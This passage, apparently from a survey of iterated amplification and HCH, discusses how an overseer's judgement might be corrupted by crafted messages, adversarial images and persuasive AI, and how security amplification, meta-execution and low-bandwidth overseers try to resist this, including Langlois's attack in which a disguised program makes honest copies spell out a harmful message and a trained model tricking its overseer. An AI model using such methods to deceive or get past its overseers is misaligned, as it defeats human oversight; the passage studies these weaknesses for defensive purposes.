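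The risk from such a message depends heavily on whether HCH comes across it by chance or something is searching for it. Someone who picks library books at random might eventually find one that converts them, but this is far more likely if a missionary who knows them well picks the books. Voting can help with chance finds, because one copy may run into a dangerous argument that the other two don't, but all three copies read an argument that is in the question itself.

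One remedy is to give H rules. H might promise never to run an open-ended search through possible texts or programs, and to answer "I can't explore that safely" to questions about politics or decision theory. The idea is that people have produced few dangerous texts throughout history, so an HCH that sticks to ordinary human ways of thinking should be fairly safe. If whole areas are banned, the designers also don't have to predict each dangerous message.

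Copies could also inspect each other's work and remove any copy that seems corrupted, which roughly doubles the work. Christiano expects deliberate precautions like this to keep up as the tree grows, because inspectors look for problems that the rest of the tree only encounters by accident. But an inspector who reads everything a copy has read will also read the argument that corrupted it, and could be corrupted the same way, since the inspector is also H. Related proposals limit how much the copies can send each other, or have AI systems debate whether a message is safe to read.

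These precautions make the system slower and leave some questions unanswered, so a developer who skips them could get ahead. The model also has to follow the rulebook in situations that never came up in training. If H always followed the rules during training but never had a very strong reason to break them, the examples don't determine what the trained model will do when it has one.

Wei Dai has two further objections. The first is that banning dangerous searches inside HCH doesn't stop anyone else from running them. A rival AI could search for a message that looks innocent but leads some part of HCH to write the dangerous question itself. The remedies therefore mainly suit an early system that no AI-assisted opponent can reach, which may describe a research assistant in a locked laboratory but not a product that answers questions from the public.

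His other objection concerns the questions that HCH would refuse to answer. If technology is advancing faster than wisdom, people need help with moral and political questions at least as much as with engineering, but the rulebook forbids HCH from giving it. One answer is to use the first system to help build a better one, and leave politics until then. This is less convincing for decision theory, which researchers may need in order to build the better system. A rival or possible partner could also confront people at any time with a problem in decision theory, which they would have to solve without HCH's help.

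### Are human values like a machine-learning system?

Wei Dai's deeper worry is that H may be much less reliable than H seems. Machine-learning systems often work well on inputs like those in their training data and fail on unfamiliar ones. He sees no reason for human values to be different, since evolution and experience shaped them in a narrow range of situations. He used to think people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. Now he thinks people may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with no clear border, and often behave badly outside it.

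A designer can hope to find or avoid most of H's bugs if they are only occasional. But if H is sensible only on a small region of inputs, the designer has to know where that region ends, and a growing tree of copies is likely to reach inputs outside it.

Other researchers think the comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange, and distrust their first reaction. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones people evolved in, whereas image-recognition systems can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on. Wei Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but he points out that they sometimes fail together, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He gives cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where human persuaders got past both, and he doubts the check would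 hold against something that searched harder for ways to do so.

Christiano accepts that people behave badly on some inputs. He disagrees about how much the comparison with neural networks adds, because the ways of protecting a person are quite different from the ways of protecting a network. He hopes to make the bad inputs harder to find.

### Images that mislead people

Adversarial images come closest to directly testing the comparison. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has slightly altered, using a computer search, to make a neural network misidentify it, for instance by mistaking a cat for a dog. Such images often fool networks other than the one used to make them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a blur that imitates the human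 eye. They showed each image to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second and asked, for example, whether it was a cat or a dog.

People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the researchers turned the added pattern upside down, so the pattern wasn't just making the pictures harder to see. When neither option was correct, people were more likely than chance to choose the one the pattern favoured. But the images generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

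More time doesn't remove the influence completely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. The picture wasn't of a cat, but the researchers had altered one version to push neural networks towards the label "cat". In an experiment with 389 people, the smallest alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. People chose the altered version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a neural network chose it 85.3% of the time.

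A two-point lean that hardly matters in one person can decide a large vote. If 10,001 copies voted, and each independently had a 52% chance of following the alteration, the majority would follow it more than 99.9% of the time. This applies only when nothing else favours either answer, and people made few mistakes when the same researchers simply asked them what a picture showed. The researchers also found that some images influenced separate groups of people in the same direction, so even if H were made up of several different people, they might still share weak points.

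The size of the effect depends on how well the attacker's model matches human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained on adversarial images to resist small alterations. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With larger alterations designed using the resistant networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal out of nine, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

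Alterations this strong may make the picture look like a different animal, so it is debatable whether people are making a mistake. The experiment still shows that someone with a good model of human vision can influence what people see much more precisely than someone with a poor one. Iterated amplification trains a model of the overseer's answers, and that model could be just as useful to an attacker.

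Other evidence suggests that people and networks have less in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested several kinds of adversarial images and found that people's agreement with networks was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colours and other superficial features. When the experiments controlled for this, agreement fell to near chance. So an image that fools a network may not fool a person, and the strong results depend on carefully chosen networks and images.

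### Messages that persuade people

H would mostly read text, so experiments on persuasion are closer to H's situation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so training a model on what people find convincing could make it less accurate too.

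AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study in which both tried to change people's minds about British policies in written conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average, even though 43 of the debaters tried again after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

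Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It produced an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Limiting how much H reads would therefore probably help, but the limited AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, who moved opinions by almost ten points.

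Conversations with AI can change people's actions as well as their stated beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. How much people felt they had learned correlated with changes in their opinions, but not with changes in their actions. If H behaved the same way, asking H whether a message was informative would be a poor test of whether it influenced what H did next.

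These results come from conversations that researchers set up to persuade people, and persuasion is much weaker when a model argues its case only where the subject fits the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the people who had the slanted chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

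H wouldn't have this protection, because H has to read the model's messages about whatever question H is working on. A smaller test in the same study is a better comparison. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. H would be in roughly the same position if the model had a hidden slant, because the topic is fixed, H has to engage with it, and nobody has told H which way the model leans.

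But none of these studies turned a careful, forewarned person against their task. The participants had no task to protect, no rulebook, and no colleague to ask for a second opinion. Changing your mind about basic income after hearing an argument isn't a failure of judgement in itself, and it is very different from deciding to deceive the person you work for. A closer test would warn participants that the assistant might be working against them, give them a client to advise, and reward the assistant for getting them to give bad advice.

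## Can security amplification protect an overseer whose weak points are unknown?

Voting fails against an attack because every copy of H reads the same message and reacts the same way. In 2016, Christiano proposed that no copy should read the whole message. Each copy sees a piece that is hopefully too small to corrupt it, and the copies still work out an answer together. He calls the goal security amplification and his method meta-execution.

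A rulebook can ban the dangerous topics its writers have thought of, but a cleverer opponent may find others. Security amplification is meant to protect H from attacks nobody has discovered yet.

### Measuring security by the attacker's effort

Christiano measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, where behaving badly roughly means failing to do even approximately what its users want. He prefers this to measuring the share of inputs that cause bad behavior. Only one code in a million opens a safe with a six-digit lock, whether the owner chose the code at random or used a birthday, but a thief will find the birthday much sooner.

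Each round of security amplification has to multiply the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find a message that turns H against the user. Thirty rounds would raise this to about a month if each round added a day, but to about three million years if each round doubled the time.

The designers distill the system after every round so that its answer time doesn't multiply in the same way. Christiano imagines a system that answers in a second and a more secure version, built from many copies of it, that takes a day. Distillation brings the time back down to a second. Without it, another round would replace each of the day's 86,400 seconds with a day, and one answer would take about 237 years.

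Security amplification requires H to be fairly secure already, because splitting up messages wouldn't help if random messages often made H fail. Christiano thinks a careful person is secure enough, because other people can't reliably make such a person misbehave. Security amplification removes only the weak points that come from the human, and training can add new ones. It also can't protect H from the model H is training, because distillation already requires an overseer who can tell what that model is doing.

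### Reading a sentence without seeing it

In meta-execution, a message consists of text and pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [1], that stands for another message or for a copy of H. A copy sees the label but not what it stands for. The copy can follow the pointer, start a new copy, ask another copy a question, or finish by sending its answer to whoever asked.

Suppose the man considering eye surgery sends in a line from a clinic's brochure, "Dry eyes always clear up quickly", and wants to know whether it is true. The work might go like this:

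1. The copy at the top sees only "Is [1] true?" and asks a new copy what [1] claims.
2. The new copy finds that [1] is a list of six words. It gives each word to a separate copy, who sees that word alone and can answer questions about it.
3. From their answers, it learns that two of the words name a medical complaint, two describe something going away, one says how often, and one says how fast.
4. It replies that [1] is "the claim that [2] goes away within [3] in [4] of cases".
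5. The top copy asks someone else how often [2] goes away within [3]. A copy with access to medical records replies that it happens less often than [4], and the top copy answers "No".

No copy read the whole sentence, and the top copy gave a verdict without learning that the question was about eyes. The system can even write the final answer piece by piece, asking for the first letter, then the rest, and so on down to yes-or-no questions.

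This takes many steps. Each look at a message and each question uses one operation from a budget, which in Christiano's example is a billion operations. Later rounds can share the work, though. One round might split a thousand-word letter into sentences, and the next might split the sentences into words.

The system also keeps a copy of H from before H reads each message. The next question can go to that copy, so one bad message doesn't have to affect later work.

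An attacker controls the original input, but the copies write most of what other copies read and try not to write anything that could cause trouble. The attacker therefore has to steer the copies into writing the attack themselves. Christiano hopes this is much harder than sending the attack directly.

### A magic phrase

Christiano tests the idea on three imaginary weak points. In one, H fails badly on seeing the words "not playing solitaire", for no reason that anyone knows. In a harder version, just thinking of the phrase is enough, so H might fail after reading "not playing so" and guessing the rest.

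Splitting the input keeps the three words apart, but a copy might still put them together when it writes a message. Christiano suggests having copies choose their wording partly at random, so that an attacker can't control exactly what they write.

Suppose a copy makes eight choices of wording in a message, each time picking at random from four equally good options. Its chance of producing any particular wording is one in 4⁸, or one in 65,536. If an attacker made the magic phrase a possible wording of a million such messages, it would appear about fifteen times. But different copies would produce it at different times, so voting becomes useful again. The chance that at least two copies out of three produce the phrase in the same message is about seven in ten billion.

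Randomness therefore turns a systematic error into a random one, and nobody has to know which phrase causes it. But the phrase has to be unusual. If H failed on "one more", the copies would keep writing it by accident, and Christiano thinks such an overseer is probably beyond help.

### An argument that is too convincing

Suppose H judges other people's arguments well, but something much more intelligent could write an argument to convince H of almost anything. Splitting the argument's text among copies of H won't help by itself, because somebody eventually has to decide whether the argument is good. The copies would have to split up the judging as well.

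Suppose a brochure uses fifty moving stories from patients who came back to thank their surgeon as evidence that nearly all patients are happy. Someone who reads all fifty might be moved enough to accept that conclusion. A copy of the overseer that sees only "[a] is true of everyone in [b], so it is true of nearly everyone in [c]" will probably ask whether [b] is a fair sample of [c]. Another copy can then report that [b] includes only the patients who came back.

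Christiano believes that people can usually judge arguments at least slightly more abstractly than by reading them and seeing how they feel. He thinks this is largely an empirical question, which researchers could test without waiting for powerful AI. If the method fails, he thinks the most likely reason is that people can't judge arguments abstractly at all and have to read them whole.

Even if they can, is the result more secure? Christiano's test is whether you would still accept a conclusion after seeing exactly how you came to accept it. If you learned that the fifty stories persuaded you mainly by making you cry, you might change your mind. H can apply this test by reviewing an outline of the reasoning. If H is still wrongly convinced after the review, either one of the steps contains something misleading or the outline itself misled H. In the first case, the copies can split that step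 further.

An outline that misleads H is harder to deal with. H could review the review, but there might be an argument that convinces H, an outline of that argument that convinces H the first judgment was right, an outline of that review that also convinces H, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a kind of fixed point. If an attacker can find one with a certain amount of work, no number of rounds can make the system harder to attack than that.

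He isn't sure that a fixed point would be a problem. He finds it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument that would survive every review, and an argument's survival would suggest that H is convinced for reasons H endorses.

Wei Dai's example from decision theory, however, looks like a good candidate for a mistake that survives meta-execution. Someone who thinks you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can set out the reasoning, check each step and then check the checking, and it will look right at every level. If Wei Dai is right that taking both boxes is a mistake, meta-execution won't remove it. But this mistake doesn't involve betraying anyone, so the method might still protect users from an H who has turned against them, even if it doesn't protect them from H's considered mistakes.

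### An intuition that cannot be split

Some judgements have no steps to review. If you ask H how unpleasant it would be to have dry eyes every day, H might have a definite feeling but no reasons to give. An attacker could try to make an important decision depend on a feeling that is badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer.

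The copies can still use the feeling carefully. They can ask many versions of the question with different details, look for reasons why people's feelings about it might be unreliable, and treat H's reaction as one piece of evidence among others. If one copy reads a threat and panics, another might learn only that "[1] makes H panic", and can calmly consider how much that should count.

These precautions work best when H's reaction depends on how someone asks the question. If H has the same reaction to every version, and the copies find no reason to distrust it, Christiano doubts that there are clear grounds for calling it a weak point. But H might always underestimate how much a mild discomfort matters when it lasts for years. H would then give the same wrong answer to every version. A psychologist could detect this error by comparing people's predictions with how patients feel five years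 later, but that evidence would come from outside the tree.

Christiano admits that these arguments are informal. He suggests testing whether a group of people can make decisions that depend on a simple idea without any of them encountering it, even when someone designs the inputs to expose them to it. He spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and came away more optimistic. But he warns that even if meta-execution works, it will be hard to tell whether it makes the system more secure.

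### A mathematical sketch

In a later version of the argument, Christiano gives every question a level of complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy of H, and let k₀ be the level below which questions are too simple to split. If k₀ is lower than k_A, and the copies can split every question above k₀ into simpler ones, they can break any question down until each piece is below k_A, where no attacks exist. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. If a new model learns to act like the group, the designers can build another group from copies of that model, which again raises the complexity an attack would need.

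To define complexity, Christiano imagines someone asking him to make up a question at random. He might type random letters or think of something that has happened to him. Half the time, he would make up a random question, imagine answering it, and pick one of the sub-questions that came up. Let μ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with the question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

If the logarithm is base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of ten bits, and each additional bit halves that probability. So if a round of security amplification adds one bit to the complexity of the simplest attack, a random search will take twice as long to find it.

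Now take a sub-question Q′, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that could lead to it. Suppose each of them has N sub-questions. One way to arrive at Q′ is to use the sub-question method, which has a probability of one half, then make up one of these questions Qᵢ, and then pick Q′ from its N sub-questions. There may be other ways as well, so

μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32, so the sub-question Q′ is certain to be simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than one thirty-second of the sum. For this guarantee to apply, someone who sees only Q′ must have less than a one in 32 chance of guessing the original. Since 32 is 2⁵, each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

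"How often does [a] last longer than a year?" easily passes this test, because it could come from questions about thousands of treatments, injuries or jobs. But a sub-question that mentions a forty-year-old programmer with thin corneas who wants to give up his glasses probably has only one possible source, so under the formula it can be at most five bits more complex than the original. The details that help a copy give good advice also make the source easier to guess, so this kind of security takes away some of the group's abilities.

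Christiano writes that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use" about his own definition, and expects that someone can find a better one. He thinks an important part of the better definition will be that the network linking sub-questions to questions is a small-set expander, meaning that any small group of sub-questions links to many questions outside the group. Otherwise, a few dangerous questions might keep leading to one another without getting simpler.

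The argument measures security with random questions, even though a real attacker wouldn't choose questions at random. It assumes that no attacks exist below k_A, not just that they are hard to find, so a clever attacker would have no advantage there. The protection therefore depends on whether the designers know roughly where k_A is and whether every piece really stays below it.

### How many questions can people test?

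Christiano guesses k_A by imagining a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom others have briefed on every danger they can think of. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack on this person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits). He doesn't know where between these numbers attacks would begin.

Christiano suggests looking for attacks directly. Someone who makes up a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces roughly 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million and would need fifty years to reach 10⁸. But he expects people who deliberately look for attacks to find them between 10 and 1,000 times as often as people who choose questions at random. The same ten people would then need between about eighteen days and five years to find as many attacks as they would in 10⁸ random questions.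 He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and if they did, he thinks designers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

The shorter times depend on testers having some idea of what an attack looks like. They are realistic for threats and political arguments, but nobody would have a reason to try "not playing solitaire". For weak points like that, a deliberate search may be no faster than a random one, in which case the estimate goes back to fifty years. Even then, random testing can miss things, because a question that comes up on average once in 10⁸ attempts has a 37% chance of not coming up at all in 10⁸ attempts.

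Christiano made these estimates in 2018, when people would have had to write most of the questions themselves. A language model can now write a hundred million short questions cheaply, but people can't read them any faster. If H needed thirty seconds for each, the list would take one person about 500 years of full-time work.

Testers could try the questions on H′, the model that stands in for H, and show H only the ones that cause trouble. However, H′ learned from H's ordinary answers, so it might not share a weakness that H has never shown. The image experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo give reason to worry about this, because their results depended heavily on the choice of network. A search that uses a poor model of H could return many harmless questions and miss the dangerous ones.

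It may also be hard to tell when a test has found a weak point. Thirty seconds is long enough to notice that H has panicked, but a question could make H slightly less willing to tell users the truth even if H answers it normally. To detect that, testers would have to give H ordinary work afterwards and check whether H's behavior had changed, which takes much longer.

### The low-bandwidth overseer

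These limits are much stricter than many readers of Christiano's proposals had realized. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and gave $2,000 of it to William Saunders for explaining this point clearly. Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day for a task and can read whatever fits into that time. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a small fixed set and must pass everything else on without looking at it.

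Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could see at once if the set had 10⁸ or 10³⁰ members:

| Type of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical text gets a higher limit because it is predictable, and most ten-word combinations never occur in it. But an attacker has no reason to write typical text, so the designers would have to block all other text.

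Later discussions of the idea sometimes give the safe length as about six common English words. This agrees with Christiano's estimate only if someone also restricts how the words can be combined. By Saunders's figures for typical text, there are only about 60,000 likely six-word sentences, far below 10⁸. But if H may see any six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities, which is well into the range where Christiano doesn't know whether attacks exist. Even with only the thousand most common words, there are 10¹⁸.

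The limit also has to cover everything H can remember. If H reads two messages from a set of 10⁸, there are 10¹⁶ possible pairs. With four messages there are 10³² possible sequences, which is more than the number Christiano considers unsafe. A copy of H would have to forget each message before reading the next, or read messages from a much smaller set.

### Replacing the overseer with a table

If H can see only 10⁸ different inputs, somebody could record H's reply to each one and use the resulting table in place of H. A table with a hundred million short replies would fit on an ordinary phone. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge number of copies of this table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

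A table of H's responses is close to ideal for anyone who wants to treat H as a black box, because it can't respond to a new message in a way nobody has seen before, as an ordinary overseer might. People can inspect any entry, correct it, and compare it with what other people would say. As long as the entries are good, it doesn't matter whether H was tired, biased or secretly hostile.

But a table contains no common sense beyond its entries. Many people find iterated amplification plausible because they imagine thoughtful people reading a problem, discussing it and noticing when something is wrong. Saunders points out that this describes the high-bandwidth overseer. With the low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out how to reason in tiny explicit steps, and the AI then learns those steps. Christiano thinks the low-bandwidth version is most likely to work, and Saunders warns against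 combining that confidence with the intuitive appeal of the high-bandwidth version.

The high-bandwidth version may still be useful. Christiano thinks training the final model specifically to avoid its worst failures might make it secure even if the overseer isn't. Saunders suggests using a high-bandwidth system for limited tasks and a limited time while researchers work on something better. Experiments with this easier version are also a useful first test, because if people can't split a task into fifteen-minute pieces, they can't split it into pieces of a few words.

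### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

Even if the testing goes well and nothing a copy can see will corrupt it, an attacker might still be able to misuse the system as a whole. Eric Langlois won $3,000 from *Prize for probable problems* for explaining how. Meta-execution is Turing complete, which means it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given suitable copies and a suitable input. If a particular system built this way is also Turing complete, an attacker could send it a program disguised as a question, and the copies might run it.

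A brochure could contain a long table of numbers and instructions for looking things up in it. One copy gets the question "What is in row [1] of [2]?", another has to add two numbers, and a third has to turn a number into a letter. Each does its task honestly and correctly, but the letters spell out whatever the attacker wants the patient to read. Langlois compares this to a real computer attack in which the attacker makes the machine run pieces of its existing code in a harmful order, without adding any new code.

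A system that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it receives, just as people who can follow instructions don't usually obey everything they read. The copies could have a rule that they may analyse what a user sends in but never follow its instructions. But a copy that sees only "What is in row [1] of [2]?" can't tell whether it is analysing the user's input or following instructions in it. Saunders made a similar point, which Langlois added to his argument. The less each copy sees, the harder it may be for the system to notice an attack, so protecting each copy by limiting what it sees may make the whole system less secure.

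Wei Dai worries that meta-execution will add mistakes of its own, because dividing a task among copies is a lot like writing a program, and programs have bugs. Someone debugging translation software can notice that a translated sentence sounds wrong and trace the mistake to the part that made it. Copies can't do this if they never see a whole sentence. Christiano had already said that security amplification removes only the weak points that come from the human, so flaws in how people split tasks would need a separate solution.

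Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it had become clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note. In *Prize for probable problems*, he says that an earlier comment had ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification and made him lower his goals, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

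His later writing suggests two possible reasons. He accepted that people can't break some of their abilities, such as translating a sentence well, into small pieces, so the group has to get by without those abilities or learn to use outside help safely. He also accepted that well-behaved copies can form a badly behaved group unless H knows which ways of splitting a task to avoid. Either problem would mean that meta-execution needs more than a sensible person and a rule about small messages.

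Researchers then largely stopped discussing the idea. Someone later searched the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. Another reader replied that the proposal sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

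### What designers would have to know about H

Security amplification requires a lower limit on how complex H's weak points are, but not a list of them or an explanation of why H has them. If designers knew that no attack on H was simpler than 40 bits, and could keep every piece H sees below that, it wouldn't matter whether the simplest attack was a threat, a flattering story or a meaningless string of letters.

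If an overseer sees only a few million different inputs, designers could find this limit by testing every one. This would give them knowledge of a tested property, as described earlier, without a theory of the mind. The result would apply only to the overseer they tested, so they would have to test again if they gave H new instructions, a new tool or a colleague.

Exhaustive testing is already slow and expensive at 10⁸ possible inputs, and at 10¹² it would take ten people half a million years. If a useful system needs an overseer with that many possible inputs, the designers have to infer from the inputs they tested that the rest are safe too. The claim that the rest are safe is about human beings in general as well as H, and the best available support for it is that careful people seem hard to corrupt with a few words. An explanation of why very short messages do or don't change what people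 are trying to do would make the claim much easier to judge.

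## Can a person's judgement be divided into small questions?

Limiting each copy of H to a few words might keep H safe, but H loses every skill that needs more text than that. Wei Dai's example is translation. Suppose H has learned to translate by reading thousands of English phrases next to their French versions. H can use this skill on a sentence, but can't divide the skill among other copies, because H doesn't know what its parts are.

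Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot state or split into explicit steps. For a translator quoted in Longreads' *Translation Is Messy* (2018), the text calls up images, scenes and memories, mostly unconsciously. The translator starts writing only once these have formed a clear meaning, rather than going straight from the words of one language to the words of another. A copy of this translator who saw one word at a time would have very little from which to form that meaning.

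Wei Dai could think of only one way for such copies to match the best translation software. Each copy would act as a "human neuron", doing one tiny step of the software's calculation and ignoring everything H knows about French.

Christiano thought the copies could do better by working out the meaning first. In his sketch, one copy divides the sentence in two at every possible place. Other copies list what each half might mean, and others judge which combinations are plausible. A twenty-word sentence can be divided repeatedly, until only single words remain, in about 1.8 billion ways. But it contains only 210 different phrases, so the copies could avoid most of the work by reusing each other's answers.

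When Christiano tried this on an ambiguous sentence that Wei Dai had chosen, he reached one meaning fairly quickly. He said the copies would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps by searching a large collection of text for similar phrases.

The method may also require skills that H lacks. A fluent speaker can translate without knowing any linguistics, but the copies of H would have to discuss idioms and grammar explicitly. Wei Dai worried that this might be harder for a machine to learn than translation itself, so that iterated amplification would fall behind ordinary training. Christiano agreed that this limits the method in general. Translation is a weaker example today, since language models can both translate and discuss grammar, but other skills may still be easier to learn whole than to explain.

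### The impoverished overseer

Christiano accepts that people can't break down some of their abilities, but he proposes to split tasks anyway and lose those abilities. French translations, for example, would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He calls the person in this system an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions. Saunders pointed out that a table of answers could replace this overseer.

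Christiano hopes this overseer is still universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart instead of getting stuck at some level. The copies would still fail at some things one person can do because they lack the knowledge, but they could ask someone who has it. In the eye-surgery case, they don't need a surgeon's feel for which corneas look wrong if they can show the scans to a surgeon.

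They would have to decide how far to trust the surgeon, who might be mistaken or might earn money from each operation. Christiano sees this as a trade-off between the benefits and risks of outside information. It is still hard to trust a judgement that nobody can explain, but that judgement now comes from an outside adviser instead of the overseer whose answers train the AI.

If a small set of simple questions is enough for universal reasoning, the answers to them form the kind of core that Christiano hopes to find. Assuming that amplification works well, he gives about a 50% chance each to people understanding this core explicitly and to it being a messy one learned from humans. If people understood the core, designers would have a theory of reasoning and might need very little psychology. With a messy core, they would depend on something in human thinking that no one had described.

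### Arguing about a cat, one pixel at a time

Recognizing a cat in a photograph also seems to happen all at once. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a game Christiano played to see whether people could split it up. Two debaters look at a picture, and a judge who can't see it has to decide what it shows. One debater might say it is a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first has to support this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. When they disagree about a single pixel, the judge looks at that pixel.

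After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. Copies of H could then follow the same argument in reverse, building up from pixels to "cat".

OpenAI tried a simpler version with handwritten digits, in which two AI debaters, one honest and one dishonest, took turns revealing pixels to a judge. The judge was a program that had learned to recognize digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the debaters. OpenAI's explanation is that a picture probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. But the judge had learned from examples, so nobody had to describe a digit in words.

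Wei Dai doubts that the game works when people can see a difference but can't describe it. For example, a friend of two people who look very alike can tell their photographs apart immediately, but may have no idea how. An honest debater with the same skill would know the right answer but have no argument for it.

People discussing the game found other problems. One pixel isn't enough to check a claim about the contrast between two. A dishonest debater could also describe an adversarial image, in which every pixel is so close to the original that no single one exposes the lie. Describing pixels in words makes this easier, since "dark grey" covers many shades. In one game, a player revealed a pixel from what was supposed to be a black pupil, and it was a grey about a quarter as bright as white.

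### Knowing whatever another program knows

Some lost knowledge could let a model deceive the people training it, though other losses are harmless. Christiano tried to define what the system must not lose. Under his definition, called ascription universality, a question-answering system should be better informed than any computation that is at least slightly less powerful than it is.

Suppose C is a program that searches the records of ten thousand eye operations for a rule that predicts lasting dry eyes. The best rule it finds gives our patient a 20% risk. HCH, in the role of A, has read the medical literature and estimates 5%. If the rule has worked well on past patients and HCH doesn't know why, you might sensibly trust the rule over HCH. To be better informed, HCH would have to find out what pattern the rule relies on, and then either raise its estimate or explain why the rule doesn't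 apply to this patient.

Christiano calls this epistemic dominance, and defines it from the point of view of an outside observer. Let E[X] be what the observer expects some quantity X to be, and let E_A[X] be what A expects it to be. Let Φ be any suitably simple fact about what A and C believe. Then A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

The vertical line means "given that". If Φ is the fact that A's estimate is 5% and C's is 20%, the equation requires the observer to settle on 5%, because C's estimate adds nothing once the observer knows A's. A is ascription universal if this holds for every C, with A allowed slightly more computing power than the C it is compared with.

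Christiano thinks the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is universal. If the model that H is training had found a way to trick H, the trick would be among the things the model "believes", so a universal overseer should know about it too.

Someone still has to decide what a program believes. Armstrong objected that this is the same problem as working out what an irrational person wants, which his theorem shows can't be solved from behaviour alone. Christiano's definition requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable interpretation would give C, though he admits that "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition.

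The impoverished overseer causes another problem. If the observer knows French, A has to know it too, or the observer won't always defer to A. Christiano's solution is to judge A from the viewpoint of somebody who has lost the same skills. He compares this to learning that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to turn out well. The AI might still cause a chemical accident that any chemist would have foreseen, but he thinks you should be fairly happy overall. Still, he suspects that needing this reassurance reflects a flaw in his definition, and he is optimistic that a better one would avoid it.

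### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a hard case for any scheme that relies on explicit steps. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers below house x add up to the same total as the numbers above it. The friend asked for n and x if the street had between 50 and 500 houses. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every version of the puzzle at once. He said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, "the answer came to my mind".

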